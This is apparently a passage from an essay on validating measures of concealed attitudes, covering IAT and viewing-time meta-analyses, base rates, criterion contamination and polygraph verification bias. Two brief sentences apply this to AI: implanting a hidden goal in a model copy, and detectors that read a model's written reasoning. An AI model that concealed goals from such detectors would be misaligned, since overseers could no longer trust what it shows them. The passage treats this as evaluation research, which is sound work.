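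Schmidt, Babchishin and Lehmann (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children*, combined the results of 14 studies with 2,705 male participants. Those who had sexually offended against children took longer over pictures of children than the comparison groups did, with an average *d* of 0.60. The difference depended on who was in the comparison group:

| Comparison group | *d* |
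|---|---|
| No offences | 0.84 |
| Non-sexual offences | 0.57 |
| Sexual offences against adults | 0.52 |

Babchishin, Nunes and Hermann (2012), in *The Validity of Implicit Association Test (IAT) Measures of Sexual Attraction*, found similar results for IATs adapted to this purpose. Across 12 studies and 707 people, the average *d* was 0.63, and the three comparison groups ranked in the same order.

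Schmidt and colleagues explain the order by how much the groups have in common. Men who have never offended differ from child abusers in social status, cognitive abilities and perhaps other unusual sexual interests. If any of these affects how long the ratings take, part of the 0.84 does not reflect sexual interest in children. Comparing child abusers with other sexual offenders removes some of these differences. But men who have offended against adults may also be more likely than non-offenders to have a sexual interest in children, in which case 0.52 is too low. Group comparisons alone cannot show which explanation is right.

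Irrelevant differences between groups can hide an effect as well as create one. *Scoring Algorithms to Optimize Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children* (Meißner, Schmidt and Banse, 2026) cites a study in which men without past offences took almost twice as long over the pictures in general as men with sexual offences. With such groups, a researcher who looked only at the times for pictures of children could conclude that the non-offenders were more interested in children. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each man's time for pictures of adults from his time for pictures of children. Among adult participants in the meta-analysis, *d* was 1.03 in studies that did this and 0.63 in studies that used only the times for pictures of children.

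Researchers can correct for a difference like this once they have noticed it. To rule out differences they have not noticed, they would have to give the attitude to half of a set of similar people. Nobody can do this with a lasting prejudice or sexual interest, but researchers can do something similar with AI models by implanting a goal in one copy of a model and comparing it with an unmodified copy.

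### People with the wrong label

Some people belong to a group without having the attitude that researchers associate with it. In the Chicago study, the odds were nearly ten to one that students who claimed to attend church frequently or to be active members would score in the favourable half of the scale. But Thurstone and Chave found that a considerable number of students in the hostile half attended or belonged to a church. Comments on the forms suggest why. One student went to church out of habit and claimed to know nothing about religion, while another was an atheist who had nothing against the church. When such a student's score does not match the group, the score may be correct and the group label misleading.

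Criminal convictions are a much worse label for sexual interest. Schmidt and colleagues cite estimates that only about 20% to 50% of people convicted of sexually abusing children are pedophilic, meaning sexually interested in children who have not reached puberty. The comparison groups may also include people with this interest. Pezzoli, Babchishin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest and Sexual Offending Propensity* that some men with this interest report no sexual behaviour involving children.

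Wrong labels can make a good test look mediocre. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 90% of people who have an attitude and 90% of people who do not. Researchers try it on two groups of 100, but a fifth of the people in each group really belong in the other. In the group that supposedly has the attitude, the test flags 72 of the 80 true cases and 2 of the 20 others, which makes 74. By the same arithmetic, it clears 74 people in the other group. The test is right 90% of the time but appears to be right 74% of the time. If *a* is the true accuracy and *m* the share of each group with the wrong label, then

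apparent accuracy = (1 − *m*) × *a* + *m* × (1 − *a*)

A perfect test would appear to be right only 80% of the time in this study. A test that detected the label itself, for instance by picking up habits acquired in prison, would appear to be right 100% of the time, even though it would be wrong about a fifth of the people. Researchers who picked the test with the higher apparent accuracy would therefore pick the worse one. This supports Cronbach and Meehl's suspicion of a very close match.

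Schmidt and colleagues argue that, because convictions are such an impure label, the average difference they found is a lower bound on how well viewing time could perform with pure groups. The difference was larger in studies of adults (0.78) than of adolescents (0.50). They suggest that fewer of the adolescent offenders, whose victims may be close to their own age, had a sexual interest in children.

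But the result is a lower bound only if nothing else about the groups is inflating the difference. If half of the convicted men and none of an equally large comparison group have the interest, and scores vary equally among men with and without it, an observed *d* of 0.60 implies a *d* of about 1.3 between men who have the interest and men who do not. If only a fifth of the convicted men have it, that *d* would have to be about 5.7, and the two sets of scores would hardly overlap. Viewing time is very unlikely to be that accurate. Either the studies included more men with the interest than the lowest estimates imply, or other differences between the groups contributed to the 0.60.

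One response is to make the groups purer. The review *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse* describes a test in which people locate a dot on a sexual picture as quickly as possible. Dombert and colleagues gave it to 233 child sex offenders and non-offenders. The chance that a randomly chosen offender would score higher than a randomly chosen non-offender was between 59% and 69%, where 50% would be guessing. Comparing pedophilic offenders with non-pedophilic offenders did not significantly improve the results. This is weak evidence that impure groups were not the test's main problem, because the comparison involved only some of the participants and could easily have missed an improvement. Making the groups purer also requires deciding which offenders are pedophilic, and the evidence for that, such as self-report, physical arousal and the choice of victims, is imperfect.

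### Extreme groups

Researchers often choose groups at opposite ends of a scale because they can be most confident about those groups' attitudes. Few people would doubt, for example, that divinity students think better of the church than its outspoken opponents do. Choosing extreme groups makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes people easier to tell apart than they will be in ordinary use, where most are somewhere in the middle.

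If a test correlates .50 with an attitude, and both the scores and the attitude are normally distributed, researchers who use it to sort the whole population into people above and below the average attitude will be right about 67% of the time. If they try the same test only on the tenth of people with the most favourable attitude and the tenth with the least favourable, they will be right about 84% of the time.

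Early results for viewing time were much better than the later averages. According to *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia*, another review, a first study by Abel and colleagues classified 76% to 98% of people correctly, depending on the age and sex of the victims and on whether the people were offenders or controls. The average difference of 0.78 in the later studies of adults corresponds to about 65% classified correctly, if the cut-off is halfway between the groups. The early results may have been better partly because the groups were more clear-cut and partly because of how the cut-off was chosen. Researchers who choose a cut-off after seeing the scores can make a test look better than it is.

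### From a group difference to a verdict on one person

A difference of 0.8 standard deviations is large by convention, but the two groups' scores still overlap a lot. Suppose everyone has the attitude presumed of their group, scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the cut-off is halfway between the averages. The average true case then scores 0.4 standard deviations above the cut-off, and about 66% of true cases score above it. By symmetry, about 66% of the others score below it, so sensitivity and specificity are both about 66%.

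In a study with equal groups, 66% of the people the test flags will be true cases. In a population where the base rate is 5%, the result for 1,000 people is very different:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the attribute | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 327 | 623 | 950 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

At a base rate of 5%, only about 9% of the people flagged are true cases, and 5% is probably high for sexual interest in children. Meißner and colleagues report that the American diagnostic manual gives 3–5% of men as an upper limit for pedophilic disorder, and that a recent review put the average estimate for sexual interest in prepubescent children at 2.1%. At that rate, about 4% of the people flagged would be true cases.

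Better scoring does not help much. Viewing time gives a difference of 1.03 when researchers subtract the times for adults. With that difference and a 5% base rate, 11% of the people flagged are true cases, up from 9%. Raising the cut-off helps more. If the difference is 0.8 and the test flags only people who score at least two standard deviations above the average non-case, about 21% of those flagged are true cases, but the test misses nearly nine in ten true cases.

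Telling people how strong their attitudes are poses a further problem, because the scale used may be arbitrary. In their 2006 article *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, Blanton and Jaccard call a scale arbitrary when nobody knows where a given score places a person on the underlying attribute. They give the example of an imaginary measure of height that adds 200 to a height in feet and multiplies the result by 40. The measure is perfectly reliable and valid, but nobody who hears that an object scores 8,400 can tell whether it is tall until they learn that a newborn baby scores 8,060, a father 8,240 and a one-storey house 8,800.

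A known-groups study of this height measure would show that fathers score higher than babies, but that alone would not establish what a score of 8,400 means. Thurstone and Chave similarly noted that they might have found equally clear group differences if they had simply put their statements in order and numbered them, so the differences did not show that their unit of measurement was valid.

Blanton and Jaccard were particularly concerned about the public IAT website, where visitors received feedback about their hidden preferences based on their scores. They argued that researchers could justify this feedback only by linking particular scores to meaningful events in people's lives. Comparing visitors with one another would not be enough, because someone who scores higher than 80% of people may still have only a slight preference if most people have almost none.

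### Refuting bad tests

Defenders of the design can reply that it was meant to rule out bad tests and should never have been expected to certify good ones. That fairly describes how its early users presented their results. Thurstone and Chave called their experiments preliminary and were already working on a second scale to correct the defects of the first. Greenwald and colleagues wrote that their findings were encouraging but did not establish beyond doubt that the IAT was useful for measuring implicit attitudes.

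Thurstone and Chave also thought that if the scale gave reasonable results for groups whose attitudes were known, researchers could use it "with some assurance" on groups whose attitudes were not. This is plausible for an anonymous questionnaire about the church, which most students had little reason to answer dishonestly. It is much less plausible for hidden attitudes, because the people whose attitudes researchers can presume to know may be those with the least to hide. A test that separates open racists from anti-racism campaigners may fail completely with people who conceal their prejudice.

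Even for refuting bad tests, the design depends on a good choice of groups. Questions about language would have passed the comparison between Korean American and Japanese American students, so passing it rules out very little. The experiment with flowers and insects was a harder test of the familiarity explanation, because that explanation predicted the opposite result.

A measure's failure to separate the groups is informative only if researchers are confident that the groups really differ. If churchgoers had scored the same as other people on the church scale, most people would have blamed the scale. With hidden attitudes, this confidence is harder to justify. If the Korean American and Japanese American students had scored the same on the IAT, its designers could have concluded either that the test did not work or that American students in the 1990s had not inherited the hostility of a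 war and occupation that ended before they were born.

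## Behaviour as a criterion and how it gets contaminated

Group membership is a weak guide to what any one person feels, and behaviour seems a better one. Most people care about hidden prejudice because it might affect how people treat others, so a test for it should predict that treatment. If a manager turns down well-qualified Black applicants year after year, her colleagues have good reason to suspect hostility, whatever she says about herself.

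Psychologists have checked the IAT against behaviour in more than 200 research reports. The results are hard to interpret because behaviour has many causes besides attitudes. A test can also influence the evidence that researchers later use to judge it, and then even a useless test may look excellent.

### Why one act is a poor criterion

Suppose the manager has turned down only one Black applicant. She may be hostile to Black people, but the applicant may have lacked a licence the job required. A hostile manager might still hire a Black applicant because her boss sat in on the interview.

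*Understanding Implicit Bias*, by Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, makes the same point with hot dogs. Someone who likes them will often not eat one, because she is full, on a diet or trying to impress a new acquaintance with different tastes. A study that compared liking with eating on one occasion would find a low correlation, even though liking hot dogs is one reason people eat them.

A single act can also hide an attitude. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple and visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, only one of which turned them away. When he later wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. A clerk facing a polite couple and their white companion had reasons to avoid a scene that someone answering a letter did not. The comparison is imperfect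 because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple.

Attitudes predict behaviour better when the two match closely. Brownstein and colleagues cite research in which general attitudes to the environment predicted recycling poorly, while attitudes to recycling itself predicted it better. It is harder to find a matching behaviour for prejudice. Liking hot dogs clearly corresponds to eating them, but a manager who hires a man over a better-qualified woman may prefer men, or may have nothing against women but associate men with competence.

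Even a consistent pattern of behaviour may have two explanations. *Measuring Attitudes to and/or Prejudices against Groups* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, discusses the finding that people who score high on a questionnaire about "modern racism" are less likely to vote for Black candidates. This may be because high scorers are prejudiced against Black people or because low scorers are prejudiced in their favour. As with the IAT's zero point, researchers cannot settle this without a comparison group known to have no prejudice.

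### How well the IAT predicts behaviour

Three large meta-analyses have examined how well IAT scores predict behaviour. The first, published by Greenwald and colleagues in 2009, covered 122 research reports and 14,900 people, on topics from racial attitudes to consumer choices and drug use. IAT scores correlated .274 on average with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Self-report did better overall (.361), but it did worse on socially sensitive topics. For behaviour between Black and White people, the average correlation was .236 for the IAT and .117 for self-report. We would expect this pattern if people conceal their racial attitudes on questionnaires and the IAT detects them.

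Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, came to a very different conclusion. They looked only at race and ethnicity and sorted the criteria into six kinds, including body language, choice of task partner, political preferences and brain activity. They judged the IAT a poor predictor of everything except brain activity, and no better than simple questions about attitudes. For Black and White people, the average correlation was .148.

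The disagreement is mostly about which correlations to count. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) included a correlation only if a theory, or the researchers who ran the study, gave a reason to expect it. Oswald and colleagues (2013) included any correlation in which the criterion was arguably a form of discrimination. For example, one study compared a test of general preference for White or Black people with judgements of whether a Black person would be better at sport or academic work. Greenwald and colleagues left this out because someone can dislike a group without believing that stereotype, but Oswald and colleagues included it.

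Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, recalculated the averages to see how much this mattered:

| Correlations between the IAT and a criterion | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All in the 2013 analysis | 293 | .132 |
| Identical in both analyses | 100 | .259 |
| In the 2013 analysis but outside the 2009 rule | 52 | .025 |
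| 2013 analysis, using the 2009 rule | 195 | .177 |
| The same, Black and White people only | 131 | .204 |

When both use the 2009 rule, the two analyses get similar results for Black and White people (.204 and .236). Much of the original gap came from 33 correlations with behaviour towards White people alone, which averaged −.02. The IAT compares two groups, so its score doesn't necessarily predict how someone treats one of them.

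The 2009 rule is also open to bias because it relies on researchers' expectations. Researchers who find a high correlation may persuade themselves that they had expected it, and the rule will then favour high correlations. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of Project Implicit, the non-profit organisation behind the public IAT website, and three of the critics consulted for a company that offered services on legal uses of research into prejudice.

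The third meta-analysis is much larger. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 reports with 36,071 participants and found an average correlation of .10. They deliberately included weak studies, such as one that related racial attitudes to tobacco use. Because results varied so much, they expected the true correlation in a new study to lie anywhere between −.14 and .32 and thought any single average would be misleading.

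Kurdi and colleagues then looked at what the studies with higher correlations had in common. The average correlation was .37 in 13 studies that set out to test the link between the IAT and behaviour, used a standard type of test with clearly opposite categories, compared treatment of two groups and matched the test closely to the behaviour. It was .02 in six studies that did badly on these points. The .37 is probably too high, because Kurdi and colleagues picked these features after finding that most of them went with higher correlations in the same data. It is also imprecise because there were so few studies (the 95% confidence interval runs from .18 to .54).

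In 2019 Franziska Meissner, Klaus Rothermund and colleagues concluded that the IAT predicted behaviour weakly and added almost nothing to what self-report already predicted. One of their explanations was that the test is meant to measure what people like, while behaviour may depend more on what they want. If they are right, even a perfect measure of an attitude could predict behaviour poorly.

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes and discriminatory outcomes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) is a joint study by researchers who disagreed about the IAT. They gave 2,114 White Americans four indirect measures, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that could reveal discrimination. Self-report explained about 45% of the differences in behaviour, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond what self-report explained.

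Even the 2.5% is disputed. In *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, Feraco (2025) simulated 1,000 people with a single attitude and two noisy measures of it. Each measure seemed to improve on the other's predictions because each helped to average out the other's noise. When he added a general attitude to the model of the real data, the separate contribution of the indirect measures was no longer statistically significant. It was not clearly zero either, and a general attitude is hard to estimate precisely from only two sets of measures. The result depends on whether the two sets measure one attitude or two, which the statistical models above did not settle.

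### How unreliable measures hide a relation

A low correlation can conceal a strong relation if the measures are unreliable. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the IAT and a single observed act would correlate at .50 if neither measure contained random error. The IAT has a reliability of about .50 across two sittings, and suppose the act has a reliability of .30. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, or .50 × √(.50 × .30). This is about .19, less than half the true correlation.

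The formula also implies that even a true correlation of 1 would appear as .39 with these reliabilities. Researchers can raise this ceiling by observing more behaviour. Averaging ten similar acts instead of relying on one raises the reliability of the criterion from .30 to about .81, and a true correlation of .50 then appears as about .32.

The average correlation of .10 found by Kurdi and colleagues is hard to correct for unreliability. Most of the studies did not report how reliable their IAT was, and Kurdi and colleagues complain that researchers chose criteria ad hoc, without establishing that they were reliable or valid. Dividing .10 by .39 gives a true correlation of about .26, but this figure would be lower if the criteria were more reliable than the assumed .30.

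The correction is nearly useless for a single small study. The median sample had only 40 people, and at that size an observed correlation of .10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.22 to .40. Dividing by .39 widens the interval to between −.56 and slightly above 1. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the corrected interval excludes only values below −.56.

Correcting for unreliability also removes only random error. If slow reading consistently raised both IAT scores and scores on a laboratory task meant to reveal discrimination, the correction would only give a better estimate of the effect of slow reading.

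### Who or what is to blame for a low correlation

A low correlation between a test and behaviour may mean that the test is bad, that the behaviour is a bad criterion, or that no hidden attitude of the supposed kind influences behaviour. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, Machery (2021) reviews persistent problems with the validity and reliability of indirect measures, with how well they predict behaviour, and with the evidence that what they measure causes anything. He questions the concept of implicit bias itself because of these problems.

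Brownstein and colleagues reply that critics expect too much. They cite correlations of .24 between SAT scores and first-year college grades, and of .2 to .3 between IQ and income, and say they would suspect researchers of hiding failed studies if the IAT did much better. The comparison is fair for judging whether the IAT is useful for prediction, but less helpful for judging whether it reveals a hidden attitude, because an admissions office can use the SAT without claiming that it reveals anything applicants conceal.

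Researchers have a better argument for a measure when they specify in advance where its correlations with behaviour should be high. Several theories imply that an automatic attitude influences behaviour mainly when people have little motivation or opportunity to think. A 2012 meta-analysis by Cameron and colleagues tested this with 167 studies of priming measures. The average correlation with behaviour was .28, but it was about .40 under the conditions where the theories predicted a relation and almost exactly zero where they predicted none. Unreliable measurement alone would not produce that pattern.

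Kurdi and colleagues found no such pattern for the IAT. It predicted behaviour equally well regardless of how easily people could control the behaviour or whether they knew that researchers were studying discrimination. Their analysis had enough data to detect a modest effect. However, Axt and colleagues found some evidence that the IAT predicted behaviour better among people who scored low on self-control tasks and on motivation to avoid prejudice. The defence therefore has good support for priming but mixed support for the IAT, which most of the dispute is about.

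Both the 2009 and the 2018 meta-analyses also found that the IAT predicted behaviour better when its scores agreed more closely with self-report. This makes it awkward to use the IAT to detect concealment, because the test seems to work best when people's answers to direct questions already agree with its scores.

Replying to Machery in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?*, Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva argued that his findings are anomalies only for those who think indirect measures give an uncontaminated reading of stable, unconscious attitudes. Theories on which responses depend on the situation as well as the person predict such findings. This may justify continuing research on indirect measures, but it gives up the idea that one person's score reveals a lasting hidden attitude.

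### Contamination and deficiency

In 1950 the personnel psychologists Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor classified the ways a criterion can be flawed. Two of their terms are still in common use. A criterion is deficient if it misses part of the attribute, and contaminated if anything other than the attribute, including the test itself, influences it.

Suppose a company wants to check a test of hidden prejudice against the number of complaints that Black employees make about each manager. The count is deficient because it leaves out the people a manager never hired. It is contaminated because employees complain less if they fear losing their jobs. A harsh manager with frightened staff may therefore receive fewer complaints than a fair one.

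Contamination unrelated to the test usually makes a good test look worse, much as random error does. It is more dangerous when it is related to the test, because it can make a bad test look good.

Behaviour ratings can be contaminated when the raters know the scores. Suppose a company tells supervisors how their managers scored on a bias measure, then asks them to rate how fairly each manager treats people. A supervisor told that a manager is "biased" may remember an ambiguous remark and lower the rating. If this happens, even scores assigned at random would predict the ratings.

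Knowing the results can also bias researchers' judgements. Kurdi and colleagues had coders rate how closely each IAT corresponded to the behaviour it was supposed to predict. In the ratings of coders who had seen the results, the correlation between IAT and behaviour rose from about .05 to .14 as correspondence increased. The ratings of a coder who had not seen the results showed no significant relation. Kurdi and colleagues accept that knowing the results may have influenced the coders who had seen them.

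This kind of bias may not be the whole explanation, though. For self-report measures, the blind coder's ratings were more strongly related to the results than the other coders' ratings were, and the bias would produce the opposite pattern. The coders may have understood "correspondence" differently.

**A method shared by test and criterion.** Campbell and Fiske warned that any two measures may agree because they work in the same way, and this applies to a test and its criterion. Kurdi and colleagues note that self-report measures and their criteria often had similar procedures, which should have inflated their correlations. The IAT's correlations can be inflated in the same way. Oswald and colleagues included reaction time in other laboratory tasks as one type of criterion, and people who struggle with one speeded task may struggle with another.

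People's desire to look good can also affect both the test and the criterion. People who want to seem unprejudiced can give tolerant answers on a questionnaire and then behave generously in a laboratory where they know researchers are watching. Their answers will predict their behaviour well, although neither shows what they would do in private. Some of the 45% that self-report explained in the study by Axt and colleagues may have come from this desire. Observed behaviour is therefore a particularly doubtful criterion for a concealed attitude, because it favours the measure that people can most easily fake. A similar problem arises when researchers label an AI model's goal from its written reasoning and then test a detector that reads the same reasoning.

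Even a perfectly accurate criterion can mislead if the test determines which cases it is available for. The polygraph is the best-known example.

### Confessions and the polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In the most common format for criminal cases, some questions are about the crime ("Did you take the money?") and others are about vague misdeeds that almost everyone has committed ("Have you ever lied to get out of trouble?"). The theory is that guilty people react more strongly to the questions about the crime, while innocent people worry more about the others. The examiner fails suspects who react more strongly to the crime questions.

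To measure how often examiners are right, researchers need to know which suspects were guilty. In field studies of real police cases, they have usually relied on confessions. A confession seems an excellent criterion because few people admit to a serious crime they did not commit, and it usually gives investigators more information than a judge's verdict or a detective's opinion.

The way examiners obtain confessions contaminates them as a criterion. When a suspect fails a polygraph test, the examiner typically says so and presses for an admission. When a suspect passes, the examiner has no reason to do this, and the police may turn their attention to someone else. William Iacono, an American psychologist and long-standing critic of the polygraph, pointed out that a test with no validity could look perfect under these conditions.

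Suppose an examiner decides each result by tossing a coin. Of 100 guilty suspects, 50 fail and 50 pass. The examiner interrogates the 50 who failed, and 20 of them confess. The 50 who passed go home, and nobody ever proves their guilt. A researcher who later collects the cases with a confession finds 20 guilty suspects who all failed the test, so the coin appears to have been right in every verified case, although it was wrong about half of the guilty suspects.

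The same process can make the test look more accurate with innocent people than it is. Researchers often count a suspect as innocent when someone else confesses to the crime. In a hypothetical set of 200 crimes, each has one guilty and one innocent suspect. The examiner again tests by tossing a coin, taking the two suspects in random order and stopping as soon as one fails. As before, 40% of the guilty suspects who fail confess, and no innocent suspect does.

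| | Tests given | Correct results | Verified by confession | Correct among verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects | 150 | 75 | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent suspects | 150 | 75 | 10 | 10 |

If an innocent suspect fails, the examiner stops testing and the guilty suspect never takes the test, so nobody confesses and the mistake stays out of the data. An innocent suspect's result enters the data only if the suspect passes and the guilty one then fails and confesses. The researcher therefore sees 40 correct results out of 40, even though the coin was right in only 150 of 300 tests.

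Some guilty suspects who pass will be caught in other ways, but this helps only a little unless it happens often. Let *s* be the test's true sensitivity. Of the guilty suspects who fail, let *f* be the proportion whose guilt investigators later verify, and let *p* be the corresponding proportion of the guilty suspects who pass. Then

apparent sensitivity = (*s* × *f*) / [*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *p*]

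For the coin, *s* is .50 and *f* is .40. If other evidence exposes 5% of the guilty suspects who passed, the apparent sensitivity falls from 100% to 89%. It equals the true 50% only if suspects who pass are as likely to be verified as those who fail. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and it arises when doctors biopsy mainly the patients whose scans looked suspicious.

False confessions would make matters worse. If an innocent suspect fails the test and then confesses under pressure, researchers count the suspect as guilty and the examiner's mistake as a correct result.

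In many polygraph field studies, other examiners rescored the charts without knowing how the case ended. This prevents the outcome from influencing their scores, but it doesn't correct for how the suspects were selected. They are in the study because the original examiner thought their charts looked deceptive. A second examiner who follows the same scoring rules will usually agree, so the study mostly measures whether examiners are consistent.

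In 1991 Christopher Patrick and William Iacono tried to avoid the problem by searching Canadian police files for evidence of guilt or innocence that did not depend on the polygraph. They found it for some innocent suspects, but almost never for guilty ones. When examiners rescored the innocent suspects' charts without knowing the outcome, they were right only a little more than half the time. Studies based on confessions had suggested much higher accuracy, though this result comes from a small number of cases.

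*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, found only seven field studies that met its standards. In the median field study, a randomly chosen guilty suspect had an 89% chance of looking more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent one. The figure for laboratory studies, most of which used mock crimes, was 86%. The Council concluded that tests about a specific incident did clearly better than chance, at least with people untrained in beating them, but that the published figures almost certainly overstated accuracy in real investigations.

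Because these field studies select cases by confession, they would show high accuracy whether the polygraph was good or worthless. The polygraph may still be better than chance, but these studies provide little evidence either way. Police may find it useful for obtaining confessions, but a convincing fake might do that just as well.

### What an independent criterion costs

The simplest protection is to keep test results from anyone who rates behaviour, but this usually means giving raters less information. In the meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues, the blind coder worked from summaries and agreed with the regular coders less (.68) than they agreed with one another (.81), although the blind coder also rated only the more subjective features, which may have lowered agreement. In a company, the supervisors who know a manager best may already have heard the test result, and an outsider who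 has not may know too little to judge.

Researchers can also record the criterion behaviour before anyone takes the test. In a Swedish study by Jens Agerström and Dan-Olof Rooth, employers received matched applications from fictitious candidates who differed in weight. Several months later, the hiring managers took an IAT about obesity and answered direct questions about their preferences. Those with more negative IAT scores had been less likely to invite the obese candidate to an interview, while answers to the direct questions did not reliably predict the managers' decisions. The managers did not know that anyone was studying them when they chose whom to interview, and their scores could not have influenced decisions they had already made.

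This is better evidence for an indirect measure than most laboratory studies provide. But collecting it took two stages and required busy managers to cooperate, and those who agree to take such a test may differ from those who refuse. The criterion was also based on very few decisions per manager, so it was an unreliable measure of how any one manager usually behaves. Sending each manager dozens of applications would make it more reliable, but some managers would notice.

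A sound field study of the polygraph would test every suspect, seal the results and wait for independent evidence such as fingerprints or stolen goods. The police would have to give up the confessions that the test helps them get, which are one of their main reasons for using it. Even then, the study would cover only crimes that leave such evidence, and the polygraph matters most when there is none. In medicine, doctors could correct the bias by ordering biopsies for a random sample of the people who test negative, although this would put some burden on healthy patients. Detectives have no equivalent of a biopsy for a suspect against whom there is no evidence.

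## Human studies in which the truth was partly known

Researchers can test a measure of a hidden state on people whose state they already partly know, sometimes because they created it. Psychologists have tested people who had gone hungry, taught people to like imaginary groups, and staged a harmless crime by sending students to steal an exam, then checked whether a measure picked up the difference. Survey researchers have similarly checked their measures against official figures. The value of each study depends on which part of the truth the researchers knew before they looked at any scores.

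### Hunger and ambition in made-up stories

In the late 1940s the American psychologists David McClelland and John Atkinson wanted to know whether people's motives show in what they imagine. They began with hunger because they could vary it. Sailors who had gone about one, four or sixteen hours without food looked at pictures, some of which hinted at food, and wrote short stories about them. The men did not know the study was about hunger. Those who had fasted for sixteen hours wrote more about lacking food and trying to get it than those who had eaten about an hour earlier.

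McClelland and Atkinson knew how long each man had gone without eating. Time without food is a good indication of hunger, since nearly everyone gets hungrier over sixteen hours, but it does not show how hungry any one man was. A sailor who never ate breakfast may have felt little hunger after a long fast. The experiment showed that hunger affects stories on average, but not whether a researcher could use the stories to identify the hungriest man in a group.

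McClelland and his colleagues then used the same approach for ambition. They told some students that a set of tasks measured intelligence and leadership, and let others believe that the researchers were only trying the tasks out. The first group wrote more about doing well and competing, and the researchers based a scoring system for the achievement motive on the differences. They knew what they had told each student, but they had no measure comparable to the sailors' hours without food to show how much it had stirred anyone's ambition.

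A high score was also meant to identify a person who generally wants to excel. The experiment had not tested this, because it compared similar students in two different situations. Atkinson (1953), in *The Achievement Motive and Recall of Interrupted and Completed Tasks*, treated it as a separate question. He complained that research on motivation lacked an adequate measure of how strongly individuals are motivated. To find out whether the story scores could provide one, he examined how they related to people's memory for tasks they had finished and tasks that an experimenter had interrupted. Since the earlier experiments could not answer the question, he was checking the scores against a theory, as Cronbach and Meehl would soon recommend.

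### Attitudes made in the laboratory

Researchers can give people a mild preference between things they have never come across. Olson and Fazio (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, did this with two little-known Pokémon characters. They told 45 female students that the study was about video surveillance and asked them to press a key whenever a certain target appeared on a screen. Among several hundred other images, one character appeared 20 times beside something pleasant, such as puppies or the word "excellent", and the other appeared 20 times beside something unpleasant, such as a cockroach.

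The students later rated the character from the pleasant pairings 0.64 points higher, on a scale from −4 to +4. They showed no sign of remembering which character had appeared with which items. In a second experiment with 56 students, Olson and Fazio added an IAT on the two characters. After dropping six students who had noticed a pairing, they found the expected preference on both the IAT and the ratings, which correlated at .39.

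This comes closer than most studies to creating a hidden attitude, because the students apparently did not know where their preference came from, though their ratings show they could report the preference itself. But Olson and Fazio knew only which pairings each student had seen, not which preference each student had formed. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the rating difference was 2.05, more than three times the average effect. If the differences followed a bell curve, only about 62% of the students preferred the character they were supposed to prefer.

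The effect has since turned out to be smaller. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the study in 12 laboratories with 1,478 people, using a procedure that Olson and Fazio had approved. They measured preferences by asking people to choose between pairs of images, so their results do not bear directly on the IAT. When they excluded people whom the original test classed as aware, the average effect was 0.12 standard deviations. With three stricter tests of awareness, it was between 0.03 and 0.05 and no longer statistically significant. However, the four estimates did not differ significantly from one another.

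An effect of 0.12 would mean that about 55% of people preferred the intended character, compared with 50% by chance. If a researcher checked a perfect measure of preference against the pairings each person had seen, the measure would appear to be right only about 55% of the time. The pairings are therefore a very poor criterion for what any one participant felt, even though they accurately record what the experimenter did.

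Stronger methods produce stronger preferences, but participants then know what the experimenter wants them to think. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006), in *Easier Done Than Undone*, invented two peoples, the Niffites and the Luupites. In their first experiment, some participants read a vivid story in which one people massacred the other. Others repeatedly saw flattering words before the names of one people and insulting words before the names of the other. The rest simply had to suppose that one people was peaceful and law-abiding and the other violent and lawless.

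Supposing was enough to produce a preference on the IAT. Gregg and colleagues had expected the story and the repeated words to affect the IAT more than supposing did, but they found no significant difference. A second experiment, with 64 students in the final analysis, gave a similar result. The students first learned to prefer one of two invented peoples. Some then had to suppose that two new peoples were equivalent to the old ones, and these students showed the matching preference on an IAT about the new peoples.

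These results may mean that automatic attitudes form very easily, or that the IAT picked up participants' knowledge of which people the experimenter had called good. Someone can know that the fictional Niffites are the villains of an exercise without disliking them. Gregg and colleagues asked participants how meaningful it was to say that they held attitudes to the two peoples, and 66% in the first experiment and 78% in the second answered at or above the middle of the scale. The results were similar when the analysis included only these participants. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check relies on self-report, which indirect measures are meant to replace.

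Gregg and colleagues also used self-report to decide who stayed in the first experiment. They excluded 14 of the 46 schoolgirls for mixing up which group was supposed to be good. The researchers had not created the intended attitude in these girls, and they discovered this only by asking them.

The third experiment shows how quickly researchers can stop knowing what the true attitude is. After 51 students at Yale had learned to prefer one of two peoples, the experimenter told some of them that a programming error had swapped the descriptions, and asked them to repeat the tests while supposing the opposite of what they had learned. Their ratings reversed, but their IAT scores still showed a preference for the people they had first learned to like. In a fourth experiment, a detailed story about how the two peoples had changed character did not readily reverse the IAT scores either.

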